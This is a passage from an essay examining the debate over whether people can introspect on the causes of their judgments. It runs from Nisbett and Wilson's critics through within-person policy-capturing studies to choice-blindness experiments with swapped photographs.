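Smith and Miller replied in 1978 with *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, in the same journal as the original article. They suspected that Nisbett and Wilson were protecting attribution theory from an awkward finding. In studies like the one with the placebo pills for insomnia, people's behaviour changed as the theory predicted, but when researchers asked, people did not report the attributions that were supposed to have caused the change. If people cannot report such attributions, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, the missing reports don't count against the theory. That motive would not make the argument wrong, and most of Smith and Miller's reply addressed the argument itself.

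One objection was that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causality in a way that denied participants the information they needed. In the experiments, a fact counted as influencing a response if people who encountered it responded differently from people who did not. A participant who had read only one file could not see that difference. MacCoun (1983), who reviewed the dispute in the master's thesis *In Search of Introspection*, added that the researchers could not have seen it either without comparing the groups.

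Part of this objection supports Nisbett and Wilson. If a woman can't tell whether the spilled coffee affected her rating without knowing how she would have rated the applicant otherwise, then, as they claimed, she can't simply observe the cause of her rating. The objection is more damaging to the way they scored her answer, which was about her own rating and not about the group.

Smith and Miller also argued that nothing could prove the thesis false, because it explained both accurate and inaccurate reports. They warned that researchers might call a cause plausible only because people had reported it correctly.

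The experiment with the job applicant largely resolves this worry. Nisbett and Bellows predicted beforehand which reports would be accurate, and the observers' answers measured plausibility independently of whether the participants were right. Participants could have been more accurate than the observers, which would have counted against the thesis. MacCoun thought the flaw was not fatal, but that researchers needed to settle their definitions before collecting data.

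The thesis is harder to test when participants are more accurate than observers, because Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed for such cases. They accepted that a man may know he loathes being slapped on the back by strangers, and so explain his irritation better than an observer could. They also accepted that people know what they were attending to and what they intended. But they classed all this as knowledge of mental *content*, and denied that it gave access to mental *process*. Smith and Miller replied that this distinction was circular too. Nisbett and Wilson had not defined a process, so they could say that any accurate report described content and that any inaccurate one had failed to describe process.

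Peter White developed the point in 1980. As MacCoun summarises it, any process can be divided into smaller processes without end, so the line between a process and its products depends on where one chooses to stop. Nisbett and Wilson's own article contains an example. An acquaintance told them he had remembered his mother's maiden name by first thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. They replied that he had reported an intermediate result and that the process of retrieval was still unexplained. If he had then explained how he came to think of his uncle, they could have given the same reply.

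Nisbett replied to his critics in a 1980 book he wrote with the social psychologist Lee Ross. MacCoun reports that they restated the question so that it no longer required a definition of process. They asked whether a person is aware that a response is functionally related to a stimulus, "however many or complex the links". They added that psychologists should care only about the kinds of cause and effect that people assume they know about.

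This is a good answer to White, and to Smith and Miller's complaint about undefined processes. An experimenter can vary whether the applicant spills her coffee, and record how people rate her, without deciding where one mental process stops and another starts. But Nisbett and Ross's question doesn't specify whether the stimulus and the response must be related across the group or within the person answering.

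### What averaging leaves out

Smith and Miller's statistical objection, which bears most directly on individuals, is that Nisbett and Bellows averaged the reports and ratings across participants before comparing them. This treated differences between people as error, but any special knowledge a participant had of her own reasons would show up in those differences.

Suppose the credentials lead half the participants to rate intelligence two points higher and have no effect on the other half. The average effect is one point. If every participant reports her own effect correctly, the mean report is also one point. The mean report is still one point if everyone is wrong, with the women whom the credentials influenced reporting no effect and the others reporting an effect of two points. Observers who all predict an effect of one point will match the participants' average in both cases. Close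 agreement between participants and observers on the intelligence rating therefore can't show whether any participant knew her own reasons.

Disagreement between the averages is more informative. If every participant correctly reported the effect on her own judgment, in the same units as the ratings, the mean report would equal the average effect for every fact, apart from chance. With the same units, a mismatch too large to be chance would therefore show that some reports were wrong. But the participants answered on a scale from increasing a judgment "a great deal" to decreasing it a great deal, and people may use such words differently. Suppose the spilled coffee raises half of the participants' liking by two points, which they record as a slight increase of 1, and lowers the other half's liking by one point, which they record as a large decrease of 3. The average effect is a rise of half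 a point, but the mean report is a fall of one point, even though every participant has the direction right.

Smith and Miller obtained Nisbett and Bellows's data and compared each participant's reports with her own ratings. According to MacCoun, they found small but statistically significant correlations. Participants who called a fact influential tended to give ratings above the mean. Smith and Miller considered this clear evidence that people have access to their mental processes.

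However, a woman's rating can be above the mean even if the credentials had no effect on it, or below the mean even if they raised it. Suppose the mean rating for intelligence is 5. One woman gives the applicant a 6 after reading about her credentials, but she rates everyone generously and would have given her a 6 anyway. Another gives a 4 but would have given a 2 without the credentials. If the first woman says that the credentials influenced her and the second says that they did not, both are wrong, even though their answers fit Smith and Miller's pattern.

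Participants could also have produced the correlation without any access to their mental processes. A woman who has just given a high rating may infer from it that the credentials must have impressed her, and anyone else who saw her rating could infer the same. The observers in the experiment didn't see the ratings, so a fair comparison would need observers who did.

On the other hand, the small size of the correlations does not show that access was poor. Suppose that the ratings people would have given without the credentials have a standard deviation of 1.5, that the individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the two are unrelated. Even perfectly accurate reports of the individual effects would then have a correlation with the final ratings of only

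$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.5^2+0.5^2}}\approx .32$$

Smith and Miller were right that averaging had hidden a relation between people's reports and their own ratings, but that relation is weak evidence about whether the reports were true.

Researchers can learn more by sorting people by what they report and estimating the average effect within each group. *On-line versus memory-based orientations and self-report validity* (Beauvois and Cambon, 1997) described two studies whose results can be read this way. In one, teachers assessed a pupil after seeing a questionnaire that showed how far the pupil attributed events to his own actions. Teachers who said they had paid no attention to the questionnaire showed the strongest bias in favour of pupils who attributed events to their own actions, while those who said they had relied on it heavily showed no such bias.

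If the teachers who said they ignored the questionnaire would have said so whichever pupil they assessed, the bias in their group means that the questionnaire influenced at least some of them. This is better evidence of false reports than an average over all the teachers would be, though it still doesn't identify which teachers were wrong. The other study found the opposite pattern among business executives judging a job applicant. The executives who said they had considered the applicant's questionnaire were the ones who showed the bias. So whether people's reports match what influenced them may depend on the people and the task.

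### What people can remember when the question comes

Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed a theory of this in *Verbal Reports as Data*. They argued that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, and that people draw on this information directly when told to think aloud. People who have to answer later depend on what they stored at the time. If they are asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer it, and Ericsson and Simon thought this explained the inaccurate reports that other researchers had found.

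Ericsson and Simon's theory limits Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion without contradicting most of the evidence for it. Ericsson and Simon accepted that people asked afterwards about their motives had been no more accurate than observers, and that people's reasons for what they do may often be unavailable to them. But they objected to researchers who grouped these answers with thinking aloud and the reports of trained introspectors as one discredited method.

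They used the example of someone who has just solved a problem. If an experimenter asks whether she worked through intermediate goals, she may say yes only because she guesses that people solve such problems that way. But if she immediately names particular goals, and these fit other evidence about how she reached the solution, her answer is much harder to explain unless she remembered them.

A participant in the job-applicant experiment might likewise accurately report that she had read about the spilled coffee and thought the woman was nervous. But the question was how much the coffee had changed each rating, and she had probably never noticed the size of any change. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that they had usually questioned people within minutes or even seconds. That is a fair answer to the suggestion that people had forgotten their thoughts, but asking sooner wouldn't help the participant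 report the size of a change she hadn't noticed.

Beauvois and Cambon later tested whether reports become more accurate when people keep the facts in mind. They gave 96 business students a similar file, varying the academic record, the spilled coffee and the car accident. They asked half of the students to form an overall impression of the applicant, as a personnel director would, and the other half to memorise as many details as possible. All of them then rated her on the same four qualities and reported how the facts they had seen had affected their ratings.

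Each group now had twelve effects, since three facts could each affect four ratings. The correlation between mean reports and actual effects was .25, which was not statistically significant, among the students who had formed an impression, and .97 among those who had memorised the file. The higher correlation does not necessarily reflect better self-knowledge, because the two groups' reports were very similar, with a correlation of .85, while their actual effects had a correlation of −.02. For instance, the spilled coffee affected ratings only in the impression group, which tended to find the clumsy applicant nicer and more sensitive.

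Beauvois and Cambon suggested that the students who had memorised the file had no ready impression to consult, so they used their everyday theories to choose their ratings and then cited the same theories to explain them. Their reports were accurate because their ratings fit their beliefs. This supports Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain themselves with causal theories, but weakens their claim that such explanations are right only by coincidence. If a student rates an applicant as intelligent because she believes that good grades indicate intelligence, and later gives that as her reason, the belief she cites did produce the rating.

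Beauvois and Cambon again reported averages and did not compare any student's report with the effect on that student. Such studies also remained scattered. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) described Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness studies in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, but found no programme of experiments continuing its work.

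### Other sources of the same answers

Other critics questioned whether people's answers revealed what they believed. Participants often try to work out what an experimenter expects of them, and psychologists call the cues they use *demand characteristics*. In *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), Adair and Spinner argued that Nisbett and Wilson's data did not hold up under an analysis of these cues, and that Nisbett and Wilson had reviewed earlier research selectively.

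Adair and Spinner also thought that demand characteristics, or cues about what the experimenter wanted, confounded the observer comparison. Researchers already used a procedure called the pre-inquiry, in which they described an experiment to people who did not take part and asked how they would respond. If these people gave the same responses as the real participants, the researchers took the match as a warning that the participants might have been responding to such cues. Nisbett and Wilson took the same kind of match as evidence that participants and observers shared causal theories, but the match alone can't show which explanation is right.

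Nisbett and Wilson had come close to conceding this about one of their own examples. They noted that both participants and outsiders might be highly motivated to deny that something as trivial as the presence of other people could affect whether they helped someone in need. If so, the two groups would agree because both wanted to appear decent. The whole of the job-applicant experiment is harder to explain this way, because participants had no obvious reason to please the experimenter by reporting accurately about intelligence and inaccurately about flexibility. But the answers people think are expected are often the ones they find plausible, so the objection still partly applies.

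John Cotton made a different criticism in 1980. According to MacCoun, he warned that the thesis might lead researchers to ignore what participants said whenever it contradicted the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis was wrong. The letters that Nisbett and Wilson collected from other psychologists show how this could happen. Elliot Aronson had run an experiment on how an unpleasant initiation affects people's attitudes to the group they join. He told Nisbett and Wilson that his participants "did a lot of denying" when he asked whether the unpleasantness had affected their attitudes. When he explained his theory, they typically found it plausible for other people but not for themselves.

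Whether these people lacked insight depends on whether Aronson's theory was right, because they were correct to reject it if some other process had changed their attitudes. As in the shock study, the difference between the groups is evidence that the manipulation had an effect, but it is no reason to disbelieve participants who say they did not reason as the theory describes.

### "Life itself has a between design"

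Nihm (1984) repeated the complaint about between-subjects experiments as satire. *Self-reports on mental processes* offered a recipe for proving that people lack insight into themselves. The researcher runs a between-subjects experiment with some deception and asks participants to identify what the experimenter manipulated. When they fail, the researcher concludes that they do not understand the causes of their own behaviour.

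The author was probably the psychologist Michael Birnbaum, and the article claimed to answer his own work with Steven Stegner. *The Polynomial Law* (1977), a letter that carried on an earlier joke, had praised a "Professor Sue Doe Nihm" for discovering that the degree of a polynomial is always one less than the number of stimuli. Because a curve of that degree can pass through any set of points with different horizontal positions, the law fits any data without explaining them.

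The recipe describes some of the evidence well. People in the shock study could not have known that the experimenters had not told others about a pill with such side effects. It fits the job-applicant experiment less well, because Nisbett and Bellows named each fact and asked what effect it had. Nisbett and Wilson also said that they had used deception in only a few of their new studies. In the others, participants did not have to guess what the researchers had varied, but they still had to say what difference it had made without having seen the alternative.

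Nisbett and Ross defended this arrangement. They wrote that "life itself has a between design", because we meet a warm Belgian teacher or a cold one, never two who are identical except for their warmth. People are still willing to say that a teacher's accent put them off, so it is reasonable to test them under the conditions in which they ordinarily say such things.

Nisbett and Ross also saw a problem with the alternative, a *within-subject design*, in which each person encounters several levels of a factor, as in White's own experiment. A woman who rates thirty applicants may notice that she keeps giving low marks to the clumsy ones. She could then report correctly that clumsiness influences her, but so could anyone else who had watched her, so her correct report would not show that she had introspective access to the influence.

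MacCoun replied that hardly any experiment would qualify if researchers had to reproduce life so strictly, and that psychologists generally accept within-subject designs as long as earlier trials don't distort later ones. This is a good defence of the design as a way to measure influences, but it doesn't answer Nisbett and Ross's point about how the woman learned what influenced her.

But if the question is whether her report is true, it doesn't matter that she learned the answer by watching herself. People often learn about themselves this way in ordinary life, which is less like a between-subjects experiment than Nisbett and Ross suggested. Nobody meets two otherwise identical teachers, but a golfer who notices that bad rounds put him in a bad mood has compared them with good rounds.

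Their defence of the between-subjects design also limits what they can show about any one person. Meeting only the cold teacher makes it hard for a woman to know her reason, but it makes it just as hard for the experimenters to show that she is wrong about it.

The group comparison suits a different use of people's reports. Wilson and Nisbett concluded in 1978 that research relying on such reports "may have little value as a guide to the true causal influences". A market researcher who asks a thousand shoppers why they chose a product usually wants to know what influences shoppers in general. Comparing average reports with average effects is right for that purpose, and it is a serious failing if the shoppers' reports are no more accurate than those of outsiders who were never in the shop.

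A woman who is asked why she thought an applicant was intelligent may mention the applicant's credentials, and so may an observer, because both have learned the same rule about what makes people seem intelligent. Their agreement is evidence that her answer came from that rule. But the person asking wants to know what affected her rating, and her answer is true if the credentials did raise it, regardless of where the answer came from.

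## Are people accurate when each is measured against their own judgments?

A researcher who wants to know what affects one woman's ratings can ask her to rate many applicants' files. If half of the files mention superb credentials, and the two halves are otherwise alike, the difference between her mean ratings is the average effect of the credentials on her. This average covers only her own judgments, so it doesn't mix her with people who judge differently. Smith and Miller could not do this, because each participant in the data they reanalysed had read only one file.

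Psychologists call this method policy capturing or judgment analysis. They make up cases in which several factors vary independently, have one person judge all of them, and estimate how much weight that person gave to each factor. They usually do so by fitting an equation to the person's ratings:

$$\text{rating}=b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots+\text{error}$$

Each *x* describes one factor in the case. For example, *x*₁ might be 1 if the file mentions the credentials and 0 if it doesn't. Each *b* after the first is a weight, which *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* defines as the expected change in the overall rating when that factor changes by one unit. The person also reports how much each factor mattered, and the researchers compare the reported weights with the estimated ones, often by correlating them. They make this comparison for each person and then average the results,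 whereas Nisbett and Bellows averaged across people first and then compared the averages.

The order matters when people differ. Suppose that Anna and Ben each rate four flats on a nine-point scale.

| Flat | Anna's rating | Ben's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street, large | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Quiet street, small | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Busy street, large | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Busy street, small | 4 | 6 | 5 |

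A quiet street raises Anna's mean rating from 4.5 to 6.5 and lowers Ben's from 6.5 to 4.5. If Anna says quiet streets raised her ratings by two points, and Ben says they lowered his by two, both are right. But the group's average rating is the same for quiet and busy streets. A researcher who compared their reports with the group result would conclude that each had claimed an influence that did not exist.

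Averaging Anna's and Ben's reports as well doesn't solve the problem, because the mean would match the average effect of zero even if they had given each other's answers. If the researcher asks how much the street mattered but not in which direction, both will say it mattered a lot, and the mean report will again differ from the average effect.

People's moods may respond to the weather in opposite ways. *The effects of weather on daily mood* (2008) linked the online diaries of 1,233 people to weather records and reported average effects of temperature, wind and sunlight on negative moods. *Come rain or come shine* (2011) looked for individual differences among 497 adolescents who recorded their moods over 30 days. It distinguished four types, including "Summer Lovers", whose moods were better in warm, sunny weather, and "Summer Haters", whose moods were worse. A Summer Hater who says that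 sunshine makes her miserable may be right about herself, whatever the average effect is.

### Thirty-two strangers

Peter White presented a 1980 experiment with repeated judgments as a refutation of Nisbett and Wilson. According to MacCoun, participants read 32 short descriptions of fictitious people, each containing four kinds of information, and rated how much they would like each person. Each kind of information had four versions, and any two versions of different kinds appeared together in two descriptions. White could therefore calculate how the information had affected each participant's ratings and correlate those effects with that participant's reports. One group reported after each judgment, and another reported a week later.

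The people who reported immediately were significantly more accurate about three of the traits when White compared each person's reports with that person's own judgments. This advantage disappeared when he analysed the data across people, as Nisbett and Bellows had done, so a group analysis could miss such a difference in accuracy.

White had included the delayed group because he expected people to forget within a week how they had made their judgments and fall back on general theories. But people who report after every judgment can also be accurate without remembering how they made it. Suppose a woman's average rating is 5, and after each rating she tells the experimenter that every piece of information changed the rating by the difference between it and 5. Since each version of a trait appears on eight cards, the average of her eight reports about that version will equal her mean rating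 for those cards minus 5, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. Her averaged reports would be perfectly accurate, although she had worked out each one from the rating she had just written down.

Sprangers and colleagues (1987), in *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson*, reanalysed White's data and found no evidence that remembering the process made reports more accurate. They also criticised his design and ran their own version with 51 undergraduates, which did not support his hypothesis either. They concluded that White had not refuted Nisbett and Wilson.

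If the 51 students were split into two groups of roughly equal size, the replication could reliably detect only a large difference between them. The reanalysis is harder to dismiss because it removes the support that White's own data seemed to provide. But Sprangers and colleagues were testing whether memory explains accuracy, and people may describe their own weights correctly for other reasons. If reports are as accurate after a week as they are immediately, that doesn't show how accurate they are.

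MacCoun ran a similar experiment with 146 students. His 32 descriptions covered every combination of five traits, each with two versions. On a nine-point scale, attractive people scored 1.16 points higher on average than unattractive people, extraverts 0.97 higher than introverts, and highly intelligent people 0.22 higher than people of average intelligence. Gender and political views had no significant average effect, although liberal and conservative students might well have had opposite preferences.

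For each student, MacCoun correlated the sizes of the five effects with the influence the student reported for each trait. He ignored the direction of the effects, so a student who preferred liberals and one who preferred conservatives could both be right that politics had influenced them. The mean correlation was .35, better than chance. But accuracy did not differ reliably among students who reported immediately, students who reported a week later, and observers who had read the same cards and seen another student's ratings.

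These observers are a better comparison than Nisbett and Bellows's, who never saw any ratings. Their success suggests that participants could have reached the same accuracy by applying common beliefs about what makes people likeable, or by noticing a pattern in their own ratings. MacCoun added that observers might have imagined how they themselves would respond, and been right because students tend to like the same kinds of people.

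MacCoun's estimates of each student's weights were also imprecise, even with 32 judgments per student. If a student's ratings varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for reasons unrelated to the traits, the margin of error on each effect was about one point either way, nearly as large as the average effect of attractiveness. A student who knew her weights exactly could still have had a low accuracy score because MacCoun's estimates of them were wrong.

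### Parents, children and colleges

Wright and Rip found more evidence that people know something about themselves that others do not. In their 1981 study, again as MacCoun reports it, 140 high-school students and their parents ranked 32 hypothetical colleges that varied on five factors, four with three levels and one with four. Afterwards, they rated how desirable each level had been in their own rankings, then estimated the ratings of the other two family members.

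Asking about each level let people describe preferences that a single question about importance would miss, such as wanting a medium-sized college and disliking both large and small ones. Each person rated 16 levels in all, which gave more points of comparison than MacCoun's five traits.

People's reports about themselves were significantly more accurate than their relatives' reports about them, and accounted for 40% more variance. The relatives were unusually well informed, since they had known the person for years and had just done the same task. But a student had produced her own ranking, and unless her parents saw it too, she could use it to work out preferences that they had to guess.

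Accuracy varied widely between people, so Wright and Rip ran a second experiment to find out why. They led some participants to rely heavily on factors that people otherwise tended to ignore. These participants were less accurate than those who relied on the factors people are expected to care about. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts this difference, because repeating a common belief gives a correct description of someone's preferences only if those preferences are conventional. However, when Wright and Rip told participants to concentrate on recalling their judgments accurately, the participants were again more accurate than observers.

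In 1982, Kraut and Lewis estimated how much participants know beyond what outsiders would guess. They warned participants in advance that they would have to report what influenced their judgments. MacCoun gives the correlation between reported and actual influence as .42. After Kraut and Lewis statistically removed what observers without special information expected, the correlation fell to .15. This was still reliable, but it accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variance. So most of the participants' accuracy overlapped with what an outsider could have guessed.

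### Two months of moods

Two studies of everyday moods also analysed each person separately, but their results favoured Nisbett and Wilson. In the first, by Weiss and Brown, women recorded their mood every day for two months, along with factors that might affect it, such as the weather and the day of the week. At the end, each woman said how much each factor had influenced her mood. Weiss and Brown estimated the actual weight of each factor from the daily records, and these weights differed greatly from the women's reports. Observers gave almost the same weights as the women did.

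MacCoun criticized the study because Weiss and Brown had asked about causes without assigning women to sunny or rainy days, or to more or less sleep. If a woman sleeps longer and feels better at weekends, the equation may show an effect of sleep when her mood improved because she had no work. Her report could then differ from the equation and still be right.

Wilson, Laser and Stone (1982) avoided this problem in *Judging the Predictors of One's Own Mood* by asking people what *predicted* their moods. Daily records are enough to show whether longer sleep predicts a better mood, even if it doesn't cause one. The results were similar, so it is unlikely that people in the first study did badly only because the researchers had mistaken predictors for causes.

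These results contradict Wright and Rip's, though the tasks were very different. A student ranking colleges has all the relevant facts in front of her, while someone who feels low may not notice the weather, and many other things happen that nobody records. MacCoun thought people in the mood studies had probably paid little attention to these influences at the time, so they had little to remember when they were questioned two months later.

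The daily records may also have been too short to give precise weights. With 60 days of data, a weak correlation between one factor and mood has a margin of error of about ±.25, so the equation could easily rank two modest influences in the wrong order. This would lower the measured accuracy even of people who knew themselves well. But it wouldn't explain why the women and the observers gave such similar answers. That similarity is more direct evidence that the women were relying on common beliefs about moods.

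White reviewed the first ten years of this research in 1988. Johansson and colleagues call his review meticulous and say the empirical debate had by then stalled amid "multiple layers of inconclusiveness". The experiments differed in how long people waited before reporting, what they reported, and what observers knew, so researchers could not tell which difference had caused the conflicting results.

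### Testing the people who deny an influence

Researchers can also group people by their reports and test whether a factor affected those who said it did not. If every denial is true, the average effect in that group should be zero. If the average is not zero, some of the denials are probably false, and researchers can calculate the minimum number of false denials if they know the largest effect the factor could have on one person. For example, if the average effect among people who deny an influence is one point, and the factor could not have affected anyone by more than two points, then at least half of them must have been influenced.

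The two studies that Beauvois and Cambon described can serve as such tests. In Dubois and Le Poultier (1991), the teachers who said they had ignored the pupil's questionnaire were the most biased. In Pansu (1995), the business executives who said they had ignored the applicant's questionnaire showed no bias. Many of the teachers' denials therefore seem to have been false, and the executives' denials seem to have been true.

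But sorting people in this way can create a misleading pattern if their reports depend on their ratings. Suppose each teacher rates one pupil and the questionnaire has no effect on anyone, so half of the teachers give a 6 and half give a 4, whichever answers they saw. Each teacher then guesses whether the questionnaire mattered by checking whether it fits her rating. Teachers who saw favourable answers and gave a 6, or saw unfavourable answers and gave a 4, say they relied on it. The others say they ignored it. Pupils with favourable answers will then score two points higher than the rest among teachers who say they relied on the questionnaire, and two points lower among teachers who say they ignored it.

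This kind of guessing could produce Pansu's result even if every denial was false. Suppose the questionnaire raised every executive's rating of a favourable applicant by one point. If guessing added one point to the apparent effect among executives who acknowledged the influence and subtracted one point among those who denied it, the apparent effects would be two points and zero. The executives who denied the influence would then look unbiased.

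It can't explain Dubois and Le Poultier's result, because it would have reduced the bias among the teachers who denied the influence, and these teachers were the most biased. Dubois and Le Poultier's study is therefore better evidence of false denials than Pansu's is of true denials.

Repeated judgments by one person avoid much of the difficulty that such guessing creates. If a teacher assesses 32 pupils and denies that the questionnaire influenced her, a researcher can check her denial against the weight it had in her own ratings, without grouping her with other teachers.

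### Homes and films

The most thorough recent study of this kind found much higher accuracy than the research of the 1980s. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had participants make 100 choices, each between two options described by nine attributes. In two experiments the options were hypothetical homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third the options were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. Each experiment began with 300 people, sampled to represent the US population by age, race and gender.

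Earlier researchers generally assumed that everyone gives each attribute a weight, multiplies it by the option's score on that attribute, and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. People might decide on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they consider, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants appeared to use the full calculation. Applying it to the others could make an accurate report look wrong. For example, someone who counts the attributes on which a home is better treats a slightly larger home the same as one twice the size, but the full calculation would give the much larger home more credit.

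After making their choices, participants reported their weights and whether they had used each shortcut. The correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights averaged .80 and .86 in the two experiments with homes, and .57 in the experiment with films. Between 35% and 47% of participants described their whole method correctly, while about 17% would be expected to do so by chance.

Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve. About half of the participants choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to get a correlation near 1. Without such people, the averages fell only slightly, to .75, .82 and .52. Morris and colleagues also checked whether participants were accurate only about which attributes they had ignored. When they removed every attribute that a person reported giving almost no weight, the averages were .75, .80 and .51.

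Each new participant then saw all of one original participant's choices and could earn a bonus for describing that person's weights accurately. These observers' average correlations were .17 lower for homes and .25 lower for films than those of the people who had made the choices. This is a stronger test than Nisbett and Wilson's, because the observers could draw on the person's choices as well as on common beliefs.

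Measuring people against their own judgments does not rule out every alternative to introspection. Someone who knows from experience that she has always hated small flats can use that knowledge to explain her choices without having observed how she made them. Morris and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers of a similar age and background to the person they were describing did no better either. Morris and colleagues proposed subtly changing how people choose, in a way that nobody would expect, and testing whether people can report the change.

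Decision scientists did not expect such accurate reports. Morris and colleagues described the experiments with homes to 147 of them, who on average predicted a correlation of .44. None predicted more than .80, and senior faculty made the lowest predictions, averaging .32. The experts may have learned from the earlier literature that people know little about their reasons, but much of that literature measured something different. However, the experiments' conditions favoured accurate reports. The researchers laid out the attributes in tables, presented the choices one after another, and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

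Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured explained the variation. Some of the variation may be error in the individual scores. A correlation of .80 across nine attributes has a 95% confidence interval from about .29 to .96, treating the nine as a sample of the attributes the researchers could have used. The average over hundreds of people is much more certain than any one person's score. Researchers who train a language model to follow weights they have chosen do not have to estimate those weights from its answers in the same way.

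Other recent results suggest less self-knowledge. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) gave 471 people 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, and also had them rank the attributes. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that mattered most in their choices. About 11% would have done so by chance if the rankings and choices were unrelated and each attribute was equally likely to come first.

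Farber collected far fewer choices per person than Morris and colleagues, only three yes-or-no answers per attribute. A person may also know her weights well and still rank the wrong one first if two are nearly equal. These problems could make people look much less accurate than they are, but they would have to be severe for people with excellent self-knowledge to match so rarely. How well people can report their weights probably depends on what they are choosing and how the options are presented.

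Professional experience may not make people better at recognising the weights they give to different factors. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues' policies. They were no better at picking out policies they had stated than policies researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognise her statistical policy may therefore lack insight into her prescribing, or she may just find it hard to recognise any policy presented as a set of weights.

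Researchers don't yet know whether people can learn to do better. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* proposes training people to attend to their own thinking, then testing whether their reported weights move closer to the weights in their choices. MacCoun tried a simple version in 1983, when he told some students to pay careful attention to how they used each piece of information. Their mean accuracy correlation was .13 higher than that of students without this instruction, but the difference was not significant. With about 33 people in each group, and individual correlations that probably had a standard deviation of about .5, the difference would have needed to be at least about .25 to be significant.

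### From a person's weights to a single choice

People can correctly report how much weight they give each attribute and still wrongly explain a particular choice. Suppose a woman gives home size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20, and scores both from 0 to 1. Of two homes, one scores 0.1 higher on size, which adds 0.075 to its value, and the other scores 0.5 higher on kitchen quality, which adds 0.10, so she picks the second. She would be right to say that she usually cares most about size, but wrong to say that she picked this home because of its size, since it was the smaller of the two.

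In this example the weights are enough to work out the reason because the woman follows them exactly, which real people do not do. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) divide the variance in a person's judgments into a systematic part, which the equation accounts for, and an unsystematic part, which is unrelated to the factors in the equation. If the equation accounts for 70% of the variance, the other 30% comes from something else, such as a passing mood or a careless reading. They also note that these equations are useful models of people's judgments even when they do not match the mental operations that produce the judgments.

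A weight may also be an average of different effects. Suppose an applicant's credentials raise a woman's rating by two points when she is reading carefully and by nothing when she is tired, and she is tired half the time. Her estimated weight is one point. If she reports that credentials raise her ratings by about a point, a researcher will count her as accurate, although credentials never changed a rating by one point. Morris and colleagues assumed that each person's weights stayed the same throughout the 100 choices, and their checks suggested that this was roughly true in their experiments.

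Even so, evidence about a person's other choices is much more informative about her than evidence about strangers. Suppose a woman reads MacCoun's 32 descriptions and says whether she would like to meet each person. She says yes to 12 of the 16 attractive people and 4 of the 16 unattractive ones. If we treat these frequencies as exact, the risk ratio is 3, and the probability of necessity is between two thirds and 1 by Tian and Pearl's bounds. Attractiveness was therefore a but-for cause of at least eight of her 12 acceptances.

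Suppose she now says she would have wanted to meet a particular one of the 12 whatever he looked like. At most four of the 12 are people she would have wanted to meet anyway, so without further information about him, the probability that she is right is at most one third. She may still be right, because her answers do not show whether he is one of those people.

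## Can an experiment show that one person's reason for one choice was false?

To prove that someone gave a false reason for a choice, an experimenter has to know, from something other than the person's own account, what did or did not cause that particular choice. A denial that some factor affected the choice is easier to refute than a stated reason, because the denial is false if the factor made any difference. A stated reason is false only if the cited factor made no difference, and finding another cause doesn't show that, since a choice can have several causes.

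We can be surest that something made no difference when we know it was absent. A man cannot have chosen a photograph of a woman because of her earrings if she wasn't wearing any, and we don't need a comparison group to establish this.

### Explaining a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can produce such cases. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. In some rounds the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

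Each participant made 15 choices, and in three of them the experimenter used a card trick. A card showing the other face was hidden behind each photograph, and the experimenter passed this card to the participant while his sleeve covered the original. About two seconds after choosing one woman, the participant was looking at the other and explaining why they preferred her.

Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 exchanges, or 13%, when they happened. Afterwards the experimenters asked whether anything had seemed odd, then revealed the trick. People who then said they had noticed something could pick out the photographs they suspected. Counting these later reports, participants noticed at most 26% of the exchanges. They were no more likely to notice an exchange when the two faces were less alike. In an earlier version on a computer screen, eye tracking showed that people had looked at the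 faces both before and after choosing.

Some of the explanations cited a feature that only the rejected woman had. In one of the researchers' illustrations, a participant who picked a blond woman says he made his choice because of dark hair. Dark hair cannot have attracted him to a blond woman. It might have put him off the other woman, but that would be the opposite of the reason he gave. He might also have pointed to the wrong photograph by mistake, but this is surely rare.

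So the experiment can show that one person gave a false reason for one choice. Johansson and colleagues claimed this as an advance on the classic studies, which found discrepancies between choices and explanations in group patterns but "not for each of the individuals at hand". They counted an explanation only if three independent raters agreed that it referred to a feature of just one of the faces.

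Many explanations cannot be shown to be false in this way. "She has nice eyes" may fit both women. One participant who was holding a swapped photograph said that the woman looked kind and resembled a good friend. The woman the participant had actually chosen may have looked kind too, and the experimenters had never seen the friend. Johansson and colleagues thought that such vague explanations were probably *confabulations*, sincere but invented accounts, because people gave them while looking at a face they had not chosen. That is reasonable, but someone who chose the first woman for her eyes could say so while holding the second photograph, and the reason would be true.

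A few explanations could only have been about the original face. For example, a participant says he chose a woman because she smiled, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called this an unquestionable case of truthful report. It does show that he remembered something about the woman he chose, but he could still be wrong that her smile was the reason. The experiment can rule out a reason that names a feature the chosen face lacked, but it can't confirm a reason just because the face had that feature.

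### From exchanged photographs to ordinary ones

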